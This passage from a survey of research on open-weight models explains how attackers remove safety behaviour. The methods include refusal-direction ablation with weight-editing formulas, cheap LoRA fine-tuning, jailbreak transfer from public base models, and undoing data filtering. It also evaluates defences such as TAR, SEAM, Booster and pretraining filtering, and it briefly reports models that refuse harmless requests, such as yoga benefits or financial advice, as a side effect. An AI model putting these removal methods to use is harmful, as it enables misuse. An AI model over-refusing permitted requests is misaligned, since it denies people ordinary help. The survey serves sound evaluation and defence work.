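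Other companies still offered fine-tuning. Sawers reported in May 2026 that businesses could fine-tune Gemini through Vertex AI and Claude through Bedrock. Microsoft was expanding its service. It announced in April that customers could train o4-mini from more than 13 of its cloud regions, using a method that rewards the model for answers that score well instead of giving it answers to copy (Microsoft, 2026). It had also extended GPT-4o fine-tuning for existing customers. The same OpenAI model can therefore be closed to fine-tuning at one company and open at another, with different screening, so a robustness result for this tier needs the name of the service as well as the model.

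## Full access to the weights

A customer who fine-tunes a closed model through an API is still subject to the provider's filters and account monitoring. Someone who downloads an open-weight model runs it on their own computer without either, and can also use the attacks from the earlier tiers.

The only protection left comes from how the model was trained. Developers have tried ordinary refusal training, extra training meant to survive tampering, and leaving dangerous material out of the training data.

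### Removing the refusal direction

An attacker can disable refusal training without training the model any further. For each token, a model keeps a long list of numbers, called an activation vector, which each layer uses and adds to. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion weights and found that, in each model, one direction in the space of activation vectors largely controlled whether the model refused.

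To find it, they recorded the activations for 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests and subtracted one average from the other:

r = μ_harmful − μ_harmless.

Repeating this at every layer and at several token positions gave them many candidates. They kept the one that worked best in two tests, stopping refusals when removed and causing them when added, while changing little else. If r̂ is that direction scaled to length one, refusal ablation replaces every activation x with

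x′ = x − r̂ (r̂ · x).

The term r̂ · x measures how far x extends along the refusal direction, and the formula subtracts exactly that much.

In an invented two-dimensional example, the average activation is (5, 6) for harmful requests and (2, 2) for harmless ones. Then r = (3, 4), which has length 5, so r̂ = (0.6, 0.8).

| Request | Activation x | r̂ · x | After ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | (7, 6) | 9 | (1.6, −1.2) |
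| Harmless | (4, 2) | 4 | (1.6, −1.2) |

The activations for the two requests differed only along the refusal direction, so after ablation the later layers receive the same input for both. A real activation vector has thousands of dimensions, so removing one leaves nearly all the other information the model has computed about the request.

The attacker can make the change permanent by editing each matrix W that writes to the activation vector:

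W′ = W − r̂ r̂ᵀ W.

The edit leaves the model's activations with no component along r̂, which has the same effect as ablating that component from every activation while the model runs. It requires no gradients and no examples of harmful answers, and Arditi and colleagues estimate that it costs under $5 of computing for a 70-billion-weight model. Adding r to the activations instead makes a model refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that it could be dangerous.

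They also tested the edited models on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench. Under HarmBench's rules, each model keeps its default system prompt, but an attacker with the weights can delete it, so they ran the test with and without it.

| Model | ASR with default system prompt | ASR without it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama-2 13B | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama-2 70B | 4.4% | 62.9% |
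| Qwen 7B | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 78.0% | 79.2% |

An attacker with the weights can leave out the system prompt, so the relevant figure for Llama-2 70B at this tier is the 62.9% measured without it, even though ablation rarely works with the prompt in place. The system prompt made little difference to the Qwen models, whose default prompt is much shorter and has no detailed safety rules. Arditi and colleagues doubt that the wording explains the whole contrast, and suggest that the two model families may respond differently to system prompts in general.

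Ablation did little damage to the models' abilities. Llama-3 70B scored 79.9% on MMLU before the edit and 79.8% after. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 percentage points in the largest model of each family. Some TruthfulQA questions concern conspiracies and stereotypes, which are close to subjects that models refuse to discuss.

Later research suggests that refusal involves more than one direction. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, reviews work that found families of directions able to control refusal, and a separate direction that tracks whether the model classifies a request as harmful. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal and found that each had its own direction, although steering along any of them had much the same effect on how often the model refused.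 When the researchers ablated these directions, some components of refusal remained. These findings matter more to a developer who wants to build a refusal mechanism with backups, as Coalson and Hong tried to do, than to an attacker, since removing one direction was enough to break most of the models that Arditi and colleagues tested.

### Low-rank fine-tuning

Attackers can also remove refusals by training the model on harmful examples, as in the fine-tuning API attacks, but on their own hardware and with nobody screening the data. Adjusting every weight of a large model takes a great deal of memory. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids this by freezing each weight matrix W and training a small addition to it:

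h = W x + B A x,

where x is the input to the matrix and h is the output. A is short and wide, and B is tall and narrow. If W has 8,192 rows and columns, it contains about 67 million numbers, while A and B at rank 16 have about 262,000 between them, or 0.4% as many. B starts at zero, so training begins from the original model.

*LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, 2023) applied this method to Llama 2-Chat 70B, which was the most capable open-weight model when it was released. The work cost less than $200, including generating the training examples, and used one graphics processor. The original model refused 744 of 783 harmful requests (95%), and the fine-tuned one refused 5 (0.6%). Its MMLU score went from 62% to 63%. The training data had no requests about copyright, but adding 103 of them to the test raised the overall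 refusal rate only to 1.9%. The refusal counts measure the model's willingness to answer and MMLU measures its general ability, but neither measures the quality of the harmful answers.

The attack soon became much cheaper. *Badllama 3* (2024) reports removing the safety training from Llama 3 8B in five minutes for under $0.50, and from the 70B version in 45 minutes for under $2.50. Newer training methods cut those times to one minute for the 8B model and 30 minutes for the 70B. The output is an adapter file of less than 100 megabytes that anyone can attach to their own copy of the model without repeating the training.

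Many people never need to run an attack. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) points out that "uncensored" versions of many open models are already public. By September 2026, sellers were also offering models without refusals.

### Testing 21 models with a serious search

Most papers on tampering use their own attacks, training settings and measures of harm, which makes their results hard to compare. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, 2026) ran nine attacks on 21 open-weight models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights. Five were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had hardened against attack.

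Eight of the nine attacks fine-tune the model. Two of these use harmless data to imitate a developer who accidentally weakens the model's refusals. The other six use harmful data, and they include the competing-objectives version of jailbreak-tuning that Murphy and colleagues found very effective. The ninth leaves the weights unchanged and alters the model's internal representation of the request while the model runs.

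An attack with badly chosen training settings can make a weak model look robust. For every pairing of model and attack, Hossain and colleagues therefore let an automated search try 40 combinations of settings. They kept the one that solved

maximise S(c), subject to U(c) ≥ 0.9 × U₀,

where S(c) is the average StrongREJECT score after an attack with settings c, U(c) is the attacked model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and U₀ is its score before the attack. The attacker may thus cost the model up to a tenth of its original score.

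At least one attack raised the StrongREJECT score above 0.74 on every model, including all five hardened ones. Ordinary models with 7 or 8 billion weights reached 0.86 to 0.90. Competing-objectives jailbreak-tuning was the strongest attack on 14 of the 21 models, but its average score of 0.84 was only slightly above that of plain harmful fine-tuning, which averaged 0.82 when it updated all weights and 0.81 with LoRA. Once the attacker searches for good settings, the choice between these methods makes little difference.

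A model's score after an attack partly reflects how it behaved before tampering. Mistral-7B-Instruct tied for the highest worst-case score, 0.90, but it had scored 0.64 before tampering.

Without the cap on lost ability, the search would favour attacks that ruin the model, because StrongREJECT doesn't measure whether answers are correct and a badly damaged model can still score well by writing confident nonsense. When Hossain and colleagues removed the cap, full fine-tuning that maximised harmfulness cut Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%. Under the cap, the score had to stay at or above about 53%.

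The harmfulness scores depend on where the cap is set. Allowing a 20% loss instead of 10% raised them, especially for Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B. Hossain and colleagues also measured ability on only 560 questions, where chance alone can easily move a score by two percentage points, so some settings near the limit may have passed or failed by luck. They also compared MMLU-Pro with four other tests of ability, and when the MMLU-Pro score fell by at least 10%, each of the others did too in 79% to 89% of cases. This is good evidence that the cap excludes damaged models, but it doesn't show how often a model that passes has lost some other skill.

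Larger models were no more robust in a smaller trial with only 64 harmful examples and 30 combinations of settings. LoRA fine-tuning raised the score to 0.86 for Qwen3-32B and 0.93 for Llama-3-70B-Instruct, compared with 0.81 and 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter models in the same families.

### Training a model to resist tampering

Tamper-resistant safeguards are meant to make harmful fine-tuning fail. One method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), simulates such fine-tuning during the developer's own training. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) assumes an attacker who can change the weights in any way but can't spend a large share of what it cost to train the model. An attacker with more money than that could train a model with no safeguards.

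The developer first gives the model an ordinary safeguard, such as refusal training, and then repeats these steps:

1. Make a copy of the model and fine-tune it for several steps, as an attacker would.
2. Measure how far the safeguard has failed in the attacked copy.
3. Adjust the original model so that the same attack would work less well.
4. Train the original on harmless text so that it keeps its other abilities.

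The training minimises

λ_TR × E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ_retain × L_retain(θ),

where θ is the model's weights and E is an average over simulated attacks. L_TR is high when an attack succeeds, L_retain is high when the model loses ordinary abilities, and the two λ values set how much each matters. Working out exactly how a change in θ would affect the result of a whole attack is very expensive. Tamirisa and colleagues treat the attack as a fixed shift in the weights, so they can calculate the correction on the attacked copy and apply it to the original.

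The choice of L_TR was crucial. When Tamirisa and colleagues chose it to make the attacker's training error as large as possible, the model learned to make the error rise sharply during the first few steps of an attack, after which the attacker quickly recovered. To restrict access to dangerous knowledge, they instead trained the attacked copy to spread its predictions evenly over many possible tokens, which eventually held back the simulated attacker at every step. They report that the finished safeguards survived hundreds of steps of fine-tuning, but later teams using other attacks found them much weaker.

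SEAM, a more recent method, works by making harmful training destructive. Suppose g_harm is the gradient of the model's error on harmful examples and g_normal is the gradient of its error on ordinary tasks. One step of harmful fine-tuning changes the weights by −η g_harm, where η is the step size, so the error on ordinary tasks changes by approximately

−η (g_normal · g_harm).

If the gradients point in similar directions, harmful training also improves ordinary performance. SEAM trains the model until they point in opposing directions, which makes the product negative and the change positive, so each step towards compliance worsens ordinary performance. The model could still end up complying with harmful requests, but if the method worked perfectly, it would fail TamperBench's cap every time. The approximation holds only close to the weights that SEAM produced, so an attack that moves the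 weights far from there may avoid this effect.

Hossain and colleagues tested published TAR weights for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. TAR modestly improved robustness, lowering the worst-case StrongREJECT score by 0.12, but it also cut the model's MMLU-Pro score by more than half before any attack, from 45% to about 18%. Eight percentage points of that loss came from failing to follow the answer format, and the rest came from wrong answers.

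Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences to three models, and none withstood the full set of attacks. Some did better against a deliberately weak attack, which used at most 64 training steps and data that was 2% harmful. In that test, a defence called Booster cut the score on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07 after they tuned its settings. Under full-strength LoRA fine-tuning, every version of the defences they tuned still ended at 0.82 or higher. Booster might therefore be of some use to a provider that limits what customers can train on, but it offers little protection once the weights are public.

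### A model that never learned the answer

Refusal training and tamper-resistant refusal are meant to withhold knowledge that the model still has. Unlearning is meant to delete that knowledge after training, but a few hundred steps of fine-tuning can often restore it. A developer can instead filter the knowledge out of the pretraining data, the huge body of text from which the model first learns, so that the model never acquires it. If an attacker then removes every refusal, the model will answer questions about the subject without having learned it.

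O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this by training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on filtered text and some on unfiltered text. Their filter flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of biology keywords. One version removed all the flagged documents, about 8% of the pretraining documents. In another, a small language model checked some of the flagged documents and restored those it judged harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

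O'Brien and colleagues measured knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but not itself dangerous. Always choosing the longest of the four options scores 46%, far above the 25% expected from guessing, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model never saw the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, while their general knowledge was unaffected.

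The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards had withstood. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't restore the missing knowledge either, though it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes harmful material.

But 10,000 steps don't cost much. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that one such run costs about $50 in rented computing, and conclude that reversing the filter would take less than $100. Although filtering takes far more training steps to undo than the other safeguards, almost anyone who has the right text and knows how to train a model could afford to undo it. Those two requirements may be a greater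 obstacle than the cost, because the attacker has to reassemble the text the developer removed.

A filtered model can also use information supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the relevant abstract. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together. The practical harm may be limited, since a person who can find the right paper can read it without the model. The ability to use supplied text is useful to a company that keeps its weights private, because the company could give only vetted researchers access to a database of sensitive papers.

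Removing only part of the data may achieve very little. OpenAI roughly halved several biology datasets when it trained gpt-oss, the open-weight models listed as GPT-OSS in the prefilling tests. Wallace and colleagues compared the larger gpt-oss model with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose data had no such reduction. They trained both to stop refusing and found that gpt-oss did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict. The two models differ in other ways, so this is weak evidence about the exact effect of the missing data, but it doesn't suggest a large effect.

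### Filtering in biological models

Maiwald and colleagues, including researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, studied data filtering in protein language models. These models learn from amino acid sequences instead of text, and researchers use them for tasks such as predicting how a mutation will affect a protein. Developers usually publish the weights, and their main safeguard has been to filter viral data out of the training set.

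The team trained models with 8 million to 3 billion weights, with and without viral proteins in the data. Filtering out viral proteins weakened the models mainly on those proteins, and the effect grew with model size. To test how well the models predicted the effects of mutations, the team measured the correlation between their predictions and laboratory results. Between the smallest and largest models, the correlation for viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering but by only 0.071 with it. For other proteins, it rose by 0.232 without filtering and 0.231 with it.

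Fine-tuning on the missing sequences then restored almost all of the lost performance. The most expensive recovery, for the 3-billion-weight model, took 12 to 20 hours on one high-end graphics processor and cost $47 to $79. At the same prices, recovery cost about $15 for the model with 650 million weights and $1 for the one with 150 million. Larger models learned faster, but filtering had left them further behind, so they needed more data to catch up. Maiwald and colleagues think the cost could become a real obstacle for much larger models, but their evidence is a trend across a few sizes, with only one training run for each model.

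These costs exclude finding and preparing the data, though most protein data is public. The study also measured how well models predict properties of viral proteins, which falls short of the ability to cause harm.

Limited expertise may not be much of a barrier either. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes a case in which a non-expert in biology undid the data filtering of another biological model in a weekend with help from an AI coding agent. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that developers may also need to control access to the models or the data. They are more hopeful about controlling data, because their models learned little about a family of viruses without examples from that family.

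### OpenAI attacks its own model before release

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tested how dangerous an attacker could make it. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who had strong technical skills, specialised data and millions of dollars for computing, but could not train a comparable model from scratch. They trained the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, with reinforcement learning.

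In the first stage, the team rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its score on GPQA, the science benchmark. In the second stage, the team tried to improve the model's biology skills by training it on specialist questions and web browsing, and its cybersecurity skills by training it on hacking competitions.

In one biology test that asks for long answers about creating biological threats, the released model scored zero because it always refused. After the attack, it scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%. A safety report based only on the released model would have recorded the zero, which doesn't measure what the model can do after such an attack.

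The modified model was still worse than the human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. On OpenAI's own biology tests, it beat o3, one of the company's closed models, by a single point on one test and scored lower on the others. On tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it did about as well as o3 on average. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" risk level, which in biology means giving a novice meaningful help to create a known threat.

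The attack achieved much less in cybersecurity. The original model never refused the cyber tasks, so the attack had no refusals to remove, and training on hacking problems barely improved the model's scores. Neither the model nor o3 could complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up early on a promising approach.

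OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach High in either area. Most other developers of open-weight models had reported only how often the released version refused, so OpenAI's tests were much more relevant. Their results are still a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training dataset was small, their tools were simple, and more pretraining on the documents OpenAI had filtered out might have raised the model's abilities further. Attackers can also keep trying with better methods for as long as copies of the weights exist.

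OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss also rested on a comparison with existing open models. On most of the biology tests, at least one of them already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. The team had not fine-tuned these other models, so their worst-case capability was probably higher than the tests showed, which strengthens the claim that gpt-oss added little. But Wallace and colleagues warn that this reasoning can fail over time. If each new release is only slightly more capable than the last, a series of them could reach a dangerous level without any single release seeming like a large increase.

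### When only the base model is public

Many companies fine-tune an open-weight model on their own data and keep the result private. An attacker then has the weights of the public model but not those of the product. *SoK* and most other surveys classify this as black-box access to the product, although the attacker knows far more than an ordinary customer does.

In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) measured how much this helps. They took eight public chat models with refusal training and made five private versions of each by fine-tuning it for general instructions, mathematics or programming. They developed jailbreak prompts on the public model, then tried them on its private versions without being able to adjust them based on the replies. An attack counted only if the same prompt worked on both the public model and the private version.

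| What the attacker knows | Average success on the private versions |
|---|---|
| Not the public model | 0% to 40% |
| The public model, using standard GCG | 9% to 40% |
| The public model, using the method by Tan and colleagues | 63% to 89% |

The ranges cover the eight public models. Standard GCG often did poorly even when the attacker knew the public model. The new method did much better by favouring prompts that were likely to still work after fine-tuning. A simple classifier could predict which prompts would still work with about 75% accuracy or better, using the public Llama-2-7B model's internal activity. Tan and colleagues take this as evidence that ordinary fine-tuning leaves much of a model's internal structure in place, including its weaknesses.

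For all eight model families, the new method even beat GCG runs that had full access to the private versions' weights. This reflects how weak those GCG runs were, because anyone with the private weights could also use the new prompts.

The figures in the table come from private versions with no extra safety training, though Tan and colleagues also tested some that had it. They also propose a defence that they report makes the prompts less likely to carry over while keeping the private model useful. A real product may add filters and account monitoring. Companies that build on an open-weight model should still test their product with prompts developed on the public version, because an attacker may be able to prepare a working jailbreak before sending the product any messages.

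## Whether weight-level attacks predict prompt-level ones

A developer has the weights of its own closed models, so it can edit them during testing even if customers cannot. Such tests would be useful if the edited model's behaviour predicted how well the original will resist prompts that nobody has tried yet.

### The case for testing above the deployed tier

Testers can't try every prompt, because a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about 10^102 different strings of 20 tokens. They also have no direct way to measure how much they have missed.

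*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a developer could test a model with tampering attacks, which change its weights or internal activations, even if customers will only ever send it prompts. The idea is borrowed from structural engineers, who design buildings to carry several times the load they expect. A model that withstood tampering would probably resist prompt-based attacks too, and tampering might reveal dangerous knowledge that a search through prompts had missed.

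A model that withstands a fine-tuning attack may still be vulnerable to prompt attacks, because fine-tuning changes the model's weights while a prompt changes only its input. The best possible attack with full access to the weights is at least as strong as the best possible prompt, but a particular fine-tuning run may be weaker. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether the results of tampering attacks predict the success of prompt attacks.

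### Eleven attacks on 65 models

Che and colleagues applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and saved eight versions of the model during each training run. Adding one published model gave them 65 models in total. The original Llama model answered 70% of the questions correctly on WMDP-Bio, the multiple-choice biology test. The best version from each method scored between 24% and 32%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

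They then tried to bring the knowledge back with five prompt attacks and six tampering attacks.

| Attack | Type | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | Prompt | Uses gradients to search for a string to add |
| AutoPrompt | Prompt | An earlier gradient search of the same kind |
| BEAST | Prompt | Searches for a string using the model's token probabilities |
| PAIR, adapted | Prompt | Another language model writes and revises the added text |
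| Handwritten prompt | Prompt | Adds a fixed introduction |
| Embedding attack | Tampering | Alters the numbers that represent the prompt's tokens |
| Latent attack | Tampering | Alters activations at an inner layer |
| Pruning | Tampering | Removes the 15% of weights that seem to matter least |
| Harmless fine-tuning | Tampering | Trains a LoRA adapter on Wikipedia text |
| LoRA fine-tuning | Tampering | Trains a LoRA adapter on biology papers |
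| Full fine-tuning | Tampering | Trains all the weights on biology papers |

GCG and AutoPrompt are called prompt-level attacks here because they change the prompt, although they need the weights to compute gradients. Each attack had to use the same added text or the same edit for every question, so it couldn't simply force the right answer to one question. A higher score therefore meant that the model had regained some knowledge.

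Unlearning can also ruin a model, and a ruined model reveals little about safeguards. Che and colleagues therefore gave each one an unlearning score,

score = [(W₀ − W) − (U₀ − U)] / (W₀ − 0.25),

where W is accuracy on WMDP-Bio, U is an average of three tests of general ability, and the zeros mark the original model's results. A model that drops to chance on biology and loses nothing else scores 1. If it loses as much general ability as biology knowledge, it scores 0. Models with higher scores counted for more in the analysis below.

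### What the attacks had in common

The results form a table of 65 models by 11 attacks. Principal component analysis can show how few underlying scores per model are needed to reconstruct most of the table. One score would be enough if every attack exploited the same weakness to a different degree, while about eleven would be needed if the attacks had nothing in common. Che and colleagues found that three of these scores, called components, accounted for 89% of the variation, and concluded that different attacks exploit models in related ways.

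That conclusion needs some caution because the 65 models come from only eight training runs and one published model, and versions saved during the same run are bound to resemble each other. Che and colleagues also describe centring the data but do not mention putting the attacks on a common scale. Without that step, attacks with larger effects have more influence. If one attack's results typically vary by 15 percentage points between models and another's by 3, the first contributes 25 times as much variance, so three components could capture 89% of the total while describing the second attack badly. Fine-tuning had by far the largest effects, and the first component mainly separates the two biology fine-tuning attacks from the other nine.

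Success rates for the five prompt attacks correlated strongly with each other (0.78 to 0.97). Tampering attacks generally correlated more weakly, both with prompt attacks and with each other. Pruning and harmless fine-tuning behaved much like the prompt attacks that don't use gradients, while the two kinds of biology fine-tuning differed noticeably even from each other.

### Ranking models and setting a ceiling

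A tampering test could rank models by how easily prompts will break them, or it could set a ceiling that prompt attacks rarely exceed. Different tampering attacks served these two purposes.

Models that regained more knowledge after milder attacks (pruning, harmless fine-tuning or changes to their activations) also tended to regain more under prompt attacks. These milder attacks were better than biology fine-tuning for ranking models by their vulnerability to prompt attacks, while biology fine-tuning gave a better upper bound on how much knowledge prompt attacks would recover. To assess that bound, Che and colleagues compared the more successful of LoRA and full fine-tuning with the strongest prompt attack on each model.

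| Prompt attack | Models | Fine-tuning did at least as well on |
|---|---|---|
| Best of the five | 65 unlearned models | 64 |
| Private attack from the UK AI Security Institute | 65 unlearned models | 60 |
| Best of the five | 9 chat models, tested for refusal | 8 |
| Cascade, a private multi-turn attack from the company Haize Labs | The same 9 chat models | Usually failed to match it |

The institute's attack is the fairest test of an unforeseen prompt, because only co-authors from the institute knew how it worked. Correlations were weaker for this attack, though pruning and harmless fine-tuning still correlated with its success. The ceiling also failed on five models instead of one.

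These counts are weaker evidence than they appear, because the 65 models are far from 65 independent trials. Che and colleagues decline to treat their p-values as formal tests for this reason. The tampering results also gave only a loose upper bound on what prompt attacks achieved. On the best version from each unlearning method, the strongest prompt attack raised accuracy by 1 to 14 percentage points, while the strongest tampering attack raised it by 8 to 47. A tester could have set a safe ceiling for those eight models without running any attack, by assuming that a prompt might restore the original 70% accuracy, since no prompt got above 39%.

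The success rate of tampering attacks seems most likely to fail as an upper bound for prompt attacks when there is little for an attack to recover. On the original Llama model, which had unlearned nothing, the best prompt reached 75% and the best tampering attack 71%. Among the nine chat models, the only exception to the bound was an "uncensored" version that its maker had trained to comply with everything.

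### How much tampering adds to a prediction

Most testers will already have run some prompt attacks, so tampering is worth the trouble only if it adds information. Che and colleagues checked this with linear regression. If s₁ to s₄ are a model's results under four known attacks, the prediction for the most successful prompt attack is

predicted success = b₀ + b₁s₁ + b₂s₂ + b₃s₃ + b₄s₄,

where the b values come from models trained with other unlearning methods. Using prompt attacks alone, the correlation between predicted and actual success was 0.77. Allowing tampering attacks among the four raised it to 0.83. Squaring these figures gives the share of variation explained, which rises from about 59% to 69%.

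Some of that gain comes from having more combinations to choose from. The comparison is between the best set of four prompt attacks and the best set of four attacks of any kind. With one of the six prompt attacks held out, there are 5 possible sets of prompt attacks and 330 possible sets of any kind. The 330 include the 5, so their best result can't be worse, and with so many candidates, a few will do well by luck.

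Che and colleagues think the test understates how useful tampering attacks are for predicting prompt attacks. The two strongest prompt attacks, GCG and AutoPrompt, had a correlation of 0.88, so when either was held out, the other remained among the predictors. A new real-world attack might not resemble any known prompt attack, which would make prompt attacks less useful for predicting it. It might also not resemble any tampering attack, and the experiment can't show which is more likely.

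Tampering results did not help predict the average success of prompt attacks. They also carried over poorly to a different biology test from the UK AI Security Institute. Scores on the two tests had a correlation of 0.64. Once the researchers accounted for that, most tampering results added little. Pruning and harmless fine-tuning were again the exceptions.

### Unlearning undone in 16 steps

Fine-tuning also showed that the models had lost much less knowledge than prompt attacks suggested. Che and colleagues report that 16 training steps could reverse every unlearning method that preserved the model's general abilities, restoring more than 30 percentage points of accuracy. (They say all their fine-tuning runs took 16 steps or fewer, but their list of settings includes some with 25 or 50.) For six of the eight methods, a single step on 64 examples restored more than 25 points.

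That single step used text from biology papers that the test's creators had classed as non-hazardous. One step on such material could hardly teach a model the missing subject, so the knowledge must still have been in the model. By contrast, O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models, which had never learned the material, withstood far longer fine-tuning.

This is the best evidence for testing above the deployed tier. A developer who used only the five prompt attacks would have concluded that the knowledge was mostly gone. Fine-tuning also took much less compute. Finding a GCG string took at least 5,120 forward passes, while the longest fine-tuning run took 50 steps.

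### Whether the results extend to refusals

Most misuse testing concerns refusals, for which Che and colleagues have much less evidence. They ran the same kinds of attack on nine existing versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, eight of them trained to refuse. Three components explained 96% of the variation, but a high figure is less surprising with nine models than with 65, because nine models can differ from their average in at most eight independent ways. They found no clear correlation between the success rates of tampering and the best of the five prompt attacks. Tampering did correlate with Cascade, but usually had a lower success rate.

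Every model in both experiments derives from the same 8-billion-weight model. Che and colleagues acknowledge that others may behave differently.

Murphy and colleagues found that stronger jailbreak prompts also tended to make stronger fine-tuning attacks. This doesn't fill the gap, because they compared prompts, whereas Che and colleagues compared models. Their result therefore doesn't show which model is safest.

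### Do prompts and edits break the same thing?

If prompts and weight edits disable the same internal mechanism, one kind of attack should predict the other in models well beyond those tested so far. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) supports this view, reporting that jailbreak prompts make a model's activations much less similar to the refusal direction. It proposes that developers remove that direction during training to simulate a worst-case jailbreak.

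*HARC* (2026) gives reason to doubt that a single weight edit can represent all prompt-level attacks. It tracks two signals inside the model, one for whether a request is harmful and one for whether to refuse it. As the model read the prompt, a role-play jailbreak suppressed the refusal signal but left the harm signal intact. PAIR did roughly the opposite, and an attack that disguises requests as code suppressed both. Removing the refusal direction would therefore imitate the role-play jailbreak fairly well, but not PAIR.

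Weight edits also differ in how they change the model internally. In *No Two Devils Alike*, Leong, Cheng and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten examples of harmful answers and, separately, on ten examples that taught it a new, obedient identity. Both raised its average harmfulness score from nearly 1 to about 4.5 out of 5. Training on harmful answers weakened the internal signal for harm in the model's upper layers, while training on the new identity left that signal almost unchanged.

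Che and colleagues cite a study by Leong and colleagues as a reason why tampering might not resemble prompting. The study supports this only indirectly, because it compared two kinds of fine-tuning and did not test prompt attacks. It does show that two tampering tests can give the same score for different reasons, so a predictor based on one may not work for the other.

*Behind Harmful Compliance* (Kabir and Tiganj, 2026) extended the comparison to Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and refusal ablation all brought harmfulness close to the maximum. When asked, the models trained with reinforcement learning still rated harmful requests as policy violations, while those trained with supervised fine-tuning largely lost this ability.

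Kabir and Tiganj also told the edited models to reflect on safety before answering. On Qwen, this cut the harmfulness score from 5.0 to 1.0 for the model edited with reinforcement learning, but only from 4.8 to 4.1 for the one edited with supervised fine-tuning. On Llama, the scores fell by similar amounts, from 5.0 to 2.7 with reinforcement learning and from 4.9 to 2.5 with supervised fine-tuning, although Kabir and Tiganj present the difference between the methods as general.

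Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) give the clearest case of fine-tuning succeeding where other attacks fail, in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*. They looked for weights that a model needs for writing harmful answers but not for ordinary tasks, and set them to zero. Removing at most about one weight in 100,000 sharply reduced harmful answers under prefilling, refusal ablation and the two combined. When a model could no longer refuse, it often produced incoherent text. Fine-tuning on harmful examples largely restored its ability to answer, although some of the new answers looked like harmful instructions but had no usable content.

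This change could still protect against attackers who can only prefill or only chat, since they can't retrain the model. A developer who tested it only against fine-tuning might have dismissed it as a failure. Orgad and colleagues don't consider it ready for deployment, partly because the altered models also refused harmless requests more often, including some for financial advice.

### When every model fails

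In a 2025 talk, *Powering up AI Capability Evaluations with Model Tampering Attacks*, Casper argued that a closed model's resistance to brief fine-tuning could be the basis of a safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe to deploy. If fine-tuning brings out hidden abilities at least as well as any other method, and it fails to bring out a dangerous ability, then prompts should fail too.

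A model that withstands weight-level attacks is probably safe from prompt-level ones too, but a model that fails may still resist prompts well or poorly. Nearly every model currently fails. Casper estimated that the best safeguards then available could resist dozens of fine-tuning examples. In TamperBench, every model that Hossain and colleagues tested failed, and the ordinary models with 7 or 8 billion weights had StrongREJECT scores within 0.04 of each other after the attacks. Such a narrow range can't explain why one model takes minutes to jailbreak through chat and another takes hours.

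One remedy is to use a weaker attack. Under TamperBench's deliberately weak attack, scores diverged among the models that Hossain and colleagues had hardened with tuned defences. Booster cut Qwen3-8B's score to 0.07 but Llama-3-8B's only to 0.41, although both models had scored the same without it. Testers could therefore record how much training it takes to break a model instead of whether it breaks. These results fit the finding by Che and colleagues that mild tampering ranked models better than harmful fine-tuning did.

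It is still unclear whether such a scale would predict the success of prompt attacks. TamperBench covers more model families than Che and colleagues did, but all nine of its attacks tamper with the model, so it doesn't retest their main result.

Developers may also be able to predict robustness without inspecting or modifying a model's weights. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) estimates a model's attack success rate by comparing its answers with those of other models. Across 79 models, its combined method reduced the average error by about 5 percentage points compared with scoring a sample of five answers. With 50 answers, the advantage shrank to 0.3 points. The method is therefore useful for screening many models with few answers from each, but it doesn't test for knowledge that never appears in a model's answers.

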